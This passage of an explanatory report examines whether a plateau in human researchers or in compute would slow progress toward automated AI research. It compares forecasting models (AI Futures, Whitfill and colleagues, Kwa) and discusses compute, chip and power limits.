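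Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity would overstate the effect on research, because labour is only one input. If researchers have a weight of one third, making them four times as productive multiplies research effort by only about 1.6.

Human researchers can also remain a bottleneck when AI does most of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a human staff of fixed size working alongside AI on tasks that complement each other. More efficient AI does more work per chip, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If research consists of ten indispensable and equally laborious steps, and AI takes over nine, the staff can concentrate on the tenth and produce at most ten times as much research, however many AI agents there are. If AI then takes over half of the tenth step, the limit rises to twenty times.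 A plateau in human researchers would therefore hold back research unless AI keeps learning to do more of their tasks.

The quality of AI researchers matters as well as their number. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Philip Trammell, whose argument appears in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), adds that there are limits to how far researchers can divide up a project, coordinate and recombine their results. Standard models ignore these limits, so they may exaggerate what a million AI researchers could achieve. The same limits apply to people, so if additional staff mostly hinder one another, a plateau in hiring does less harm.

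### How strong the feedback is

Better AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute. If it were that strong, a plateau in human researchers would no longer slow AI progress.

They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and reason as follows:

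1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more research effort eventually gives about 1 percent more efficiency.
2. Making algorithms 1 percent more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the index.
3. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least 1 percent. One full point must therefore increase it by about 15 percent.

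The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive over those 16 points, each point would have raised productivity by about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent a point. However, they believe the effect is growing, and an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

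Even below the threshold, feedback would reduce the effect of a plateau in hiring. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which adds about ten points to the index annually. If each point raises research effort by 9 percent, more capable AI would increase research effort by about 0.85 a year on the logarithmic scale, three times as much as hiring contributed in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI. A plateau in staff would then remove about 14 percent of the growth in research effort, instead of 24 percent.

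This strengthens Daniel_Eth's claim, for a reason mostly unrelated to Hanson's. AIs that do research run on chips, so a company with growing compute can buy more labour without hiring anyone. A company whose compute plateaus has to divide the same chips between agents and experiments, though better software lets those chips run more of both. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson and Daniel Eth, presumably the Daniel_Eth of the forum comment, argue that once AI can do all AI research, software could plausibly improve faster and faster even with a constant amount of hardware.

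## What forecasting models predict when an input stops growing

Forecasters predict when high-level machine intelligence will arrive by simulating AI research year by year, with compute, algorithms and labour as inputs. They can stop the growth of one input and see how far the predicted dates move. The size of that shift depends heavily on what the modellers assumed about the input.

### From inputs to a date

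Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model starts with a median estimate that AGI would require 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. Research spending then improves hardware and algorithms, with diminishing returns, while companies train larger models. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, it does more of this research. Davidson assumes that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. In his simulations, automating research shortens the time between these two levels by a factor of about 2.5.

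The user therefore enters the compute requirement. Entering 10^63 FLOP gives a very distant date, and the model can't show that the number is wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes a similar criticism of all models that use the brain as a benchmark, because they assume the link between brain-sized compute and AGI.

Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 with his original settings. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), updating those settings for the growth in compute and algorithms since he chose them moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI that also covers the wider economy, predicts 2034.

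The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, released its own model in December 2025. It estimates the compute requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons instead of basing it on the brain. The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. Coding labour (people plus AI) and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run. "Research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much it learns from each. Better algorithms and larger training runs then produce more capable AI, which does more of the coding and eventually chooses and interprets the experiments too.

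Some of the model's assumptions largely determine its results. One is whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, notes that this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Another is that no amount of coding labour can multiply research effort by more than about 15 if compute stays fixed. The modellers are very unsure of this limit, with a 90 percent range of 2 to 201.

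The forecasts have changed quickly. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expected the automated coder in about 2030. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2028. In August, the project added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their work. According to the title of its 10 November 2026 update, the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all".

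### Stopping compute in 2027 or 2029

With Kokotajlo's earlier settings, the AI Futures model predicts an automated coder in 2030. In one run, a member of the team held training and experiment compute constant from the start of 2027, and the automated coder arrived in 2039. When growth stopped at the start of 2029 instead, it arrived in March 2031, about a year later than in the original forecast.

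The difference is so large because a plateau takes some years to have its full effect. Roughly half of the progress had come from larger training runs, and that half stops at once. The rest came from better algorithms, and progress on those slows only gradually because researchers keep the chips they already have.

Progress therefore continues at about half speed at first, and averages perhaps a quarter of its normal speed over the first twelve years. In 2029, the automated coder is about 1.2 years of normal progress away, which takes a little over two years at half speed. In 2027, it is about three years of normal progress away, and most of that progress has to happen after algorithmic progress has also slowed. AI also does more of the coding by 2029, which makes up for some of the missing compute.

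A late plateau in compute still slows progress after the automated coder. The model normally predicts 1.3 years from the automated coder to superintelligence. It predicts about four years if compute stops growing in 2029, and more than five if it stops in 2027.

These runs were done before Kokotajlo changed his median estimate. If the automated coder is due in mid-2028, stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 would leave about a year and a half of normal progress still to be made, which is closer to the 2029 case than to the 2027 one. The delay might then be a year or two instead of nine.

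### Tying the time horizon to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker studied a slowdown instead of a complete stop. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, they assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. They use the same kind of formula for research as in the economic estimates, with experiment compute as the only input. In the long run, A then grows at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute. If experiment and training compute grow together, the result is:

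growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, so γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

This can be tested on families of models that developers trained in several sizes with the same algorithms. On a logarithmic plot, each family's time horizons should rise with compute in a straight line, and the slope should be the same for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and measured Llama's directly but less carefully than METR usually does.

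A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in 30 data points, and 95 percent after a correction for models that had too much or too little training data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two model families decisive.

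The test supports only the first equation. Algorithms are the same within each family, so comparing members of a family can't show whether experiment compute produces better algorithms. Hanson's explanation concerns this link, which is an assumption here.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that completes them 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the wait falls in the slow period. If the flattening at the top is real, even AI that completes week-long tasks half the time arrives seven years late instead of two.

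These delays are probably too long now. They come from extrapolating a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, but it has since been doubling about every four months. At the faster pace, AI could reach month-long tasks before OpenAI's compute growth slows.

### Researchers frozen instead

Nobody seems to have published a run of the AI Futures model in which only the number of researchers stops growing. The closest published result is from when the team replaced its AI 2027 model with this one. The team lowered its projections for both compute and staff at the leading company, which delayed its forecast by about a year, but it did not separate the two effects.

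The model also isn't designed for this test. It includes the number of human coders, but it represents the people who choose and interpret experiments only by their average taste. Freezing the number of those people wouldn't change its forecast unless the best candidates were among those the company didn't hire.

The team roughly estimates that ten times the experiment compute would multiply research effort by about 2.5. A hundred times as many coders would double it, or perhaps triple it if the number of other researchers grew too. Over the rest of this decade, the team expects experiment compute to grow two- to threefold a year and staff 1.5- to twofold. Together, these figures imply that growth in compute raises research effort by about 40 percent a year and growth in staff by about 15 percent, so freezing staff would remove about 30 percent of the growth.

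A plateau in researchers would slow only algorithmic progress, and only gradually, because training runs keep getting larger. Overall progress would eventually be about 15 percent slower. If the automated coder is otherwise expected in 2030, a hiring freeze from the start of 2027 would delay it by at most about half a year.

The equation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives a similar result when researchers are included as an input. OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year, and its compute about 3.3-fold. If staff stopped growing, the time horizon would grow about 7 percent more slowly with a weight of one-third on researchers, and 16 percent more slowly with a weight of two-thirds. The date when AI can complete month-long tasks would then slip from 2029 by roughly four to nine months.

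Kwa's model shows most clearly why hiring matters so little in these forecasts. It has only eight parameters, and its main equation is:

growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

S is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of people, C is compute, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. As AI takes over tasks, the same people can concentrate on the rest, which has the same effect in the equation as hiring more people. In the standard forecast, the number of people grows by only 10 percent a year after 2029, yet AI can do 99 percent of the tasks by late 2032.

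With every parameter in the middle of Kwa's range, AI can do 90 percent of the tasks by early 2029. Freezing the number of people in January 2026 delays this by about three months, while freezing compute instead delays it until around 2070. By early 2029, the normal forecast has 20 times as much compute and algorithms about 110 times as efficient. With compute frozen, better algorithms have to provide the whole 2,200-fold gain, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

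The 2070 date moves to the mid-2030s if diminishing returns are as weak as Kwa considers plausible. The finding that freezing staff numbers has little effect is much more robust. Kwa also finds that changing the weight given to labour in research hardly changes his dates.

The table compares the three models. The last column contains the calculations above, not published runs.

| Model and milestone | Normal date | Less growth in compute | No growth in researchers |
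|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, automated coder | 2030 | 2039 (stops in 2027) | up to half a year later |
| Whitfill and colleagues, month-long tasks half the time | 2029 | 2033 (slows after 2028) | 4 to 9 months later |
| Kwa, 90% of AI research tasks | early 2029 | about 2070 (stops in 2026) | about 3 months later |

All three models support Daniel_Eth's comparison, but they are not independent evidence for it, because each assumes that compute can replace labour fairly easily and grows faster than labour. If compute and labour are poor substitutes, as in one of the estimates for AI companies, a hiring freeze would do more harm. Two of the models also assume that AI soon takes over most of the work. We can infer little from any of them about a fifty-year plateau in a world where AI never learns to do research.

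### A pause that compute makes up for

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a company that stops its research completely for a while, which is more drastic than a hiring freeze. The compute available to the company keeps growing during the pause, so when it resumes, it reaches the following milestones faster than it otherwise would have.

Suppose a company's research capacity triples every year, but the company does no research in the second year. A milestone due at the end of the third year arrives only about two months late, because most of the research would have happened in that third year anyway. If compute had stopped growing during the pause, the milestone would have been a full year late.

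This is the purest version of the view that researchers can be absent as long as hardware improves. It assumes that more compute speeds up research, but a researcher who needs a year to understand a problem may still need a year after she returns to bigger machines.

No comparable model seems to exist for a plateau in both inputs. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post about future training runs, guessed with low confidence that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed. It would take that long partly because companies would learn to make better use of what they already had.

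### An earlier forecast of a slowdown

People have expected compute growth to slow before. In 2022, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote that deep learning developers would soon be unable to keep increasing their use of compute and that the slowdown might already have begun. Training was expensive, AI chips were in short supply, and very large models caused data to back up between processors. CSET thought developers would almost certainly be unable to solve these problems well enough to maintain the previous decade's growth.

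According to CSET, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that made deep learning popular in 2012, or about 5.3-fold growth a year. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, the largest training runs grew about 1,700-fold, or 4.4-fold a year. CSET was right that growth would slow, but it slowed only slightly.

CSET also expected researchers to turn from brute force to methods for specific applications, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold. It advised governments to attract and train more researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on compute. This advice is good if compute is about to hit a limit, but much weaker if compute can grow another thousandfold, as it did.

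### Money, chips and power

The present limits are larger versions of the ones CSET described. Epoch AI argues that compute growth will slow because each expansion takes longer than the last. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data center takes one or two years, and a new chip factory takes four or five. Every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait.

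Investors also want to see returns from one step before they pay for the next, so longer waits slow the sequence. A simple extrapolation of OpenAI's growth gave a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030. Allowing for the waits moves that date to about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that builders may find ways to save time, and xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

The slowdown isn't visible in spending yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investments in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

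Some of this growth can happen only once. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so taking all of it would have given them only three to five times as much. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

Customers also compete with researchers for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If a company uses most of its new chips to serve customers, the compute it has for experiments could plateau while its total compute is still rising.

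Power is a less immediate limit. In an excerpt from Epoch AI's list of planned data centers, the largest site is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, which should draw about 2.3 gigawatts by May 2028. In *AI 2030*, Epoch AI expects training runs at the end of the decade to need gigawatts of power, nearly as much as a large city uses on average. It thinks developers can find enough data for these runs, and that the investment could pay off if AI automates a significant part of the economy.

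A complete plateau before 2030 looks unlikely without a political decision or a financial crash. A political decision is no longer far-fetched, since the AI Futures Project published a proposal in November 2026 to pace AI development by reallocating compute. A marked slowdown around 2030 is quite likely, because spending can't keep multiplying for long once it reaches trillions of dollars.

### How much room is left

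*Slowdown After 2028* estimates how quickly training runs will grow once spending on them levels off. They are projected to increase from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2022 to about 5 × 10^28 in 2028, on a system that costs $140 billion. Continuing that trend to 2030 would require a $770 billion system, which the author thinks nobody will build unless AI has become a huge commercial success. With spending flat after 2028, training runs would grow only because computation gets cheaper, by about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. The next 2,000-fold increase would therefore take until about 2050, compared with six years for the previous one.

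That gives 10^32 FLOP in 2050. A commenter on the post expected chip production to keep expanding and put later growth at nearly 1.6-fold a year, which would give about 10^33 FLOP instead. The extra compute may also help less than before. A model trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP could use as many as 1,400 trillion tokens of text, far more than developers have, so they would have to repeat their data many times or use something other than text.

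Growth from GPT-3 to 10^32 FLOP covers nine orders of magnitude, less than a quarter of a requirement of forty. If algorithms also became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2050, a generous assumption if compute growth slows, they would add 14 orders of magnitude, for a total of 23 in effective compute. Davidson's median requirement is only 13 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, so a slowdown around 2030 might delay AGI by years without preventing it. If the requirement were 10^63 FLOP of physical compute, reaching it would take until about 2260, even if compute kept growing 1.4-fold a year after 2050.
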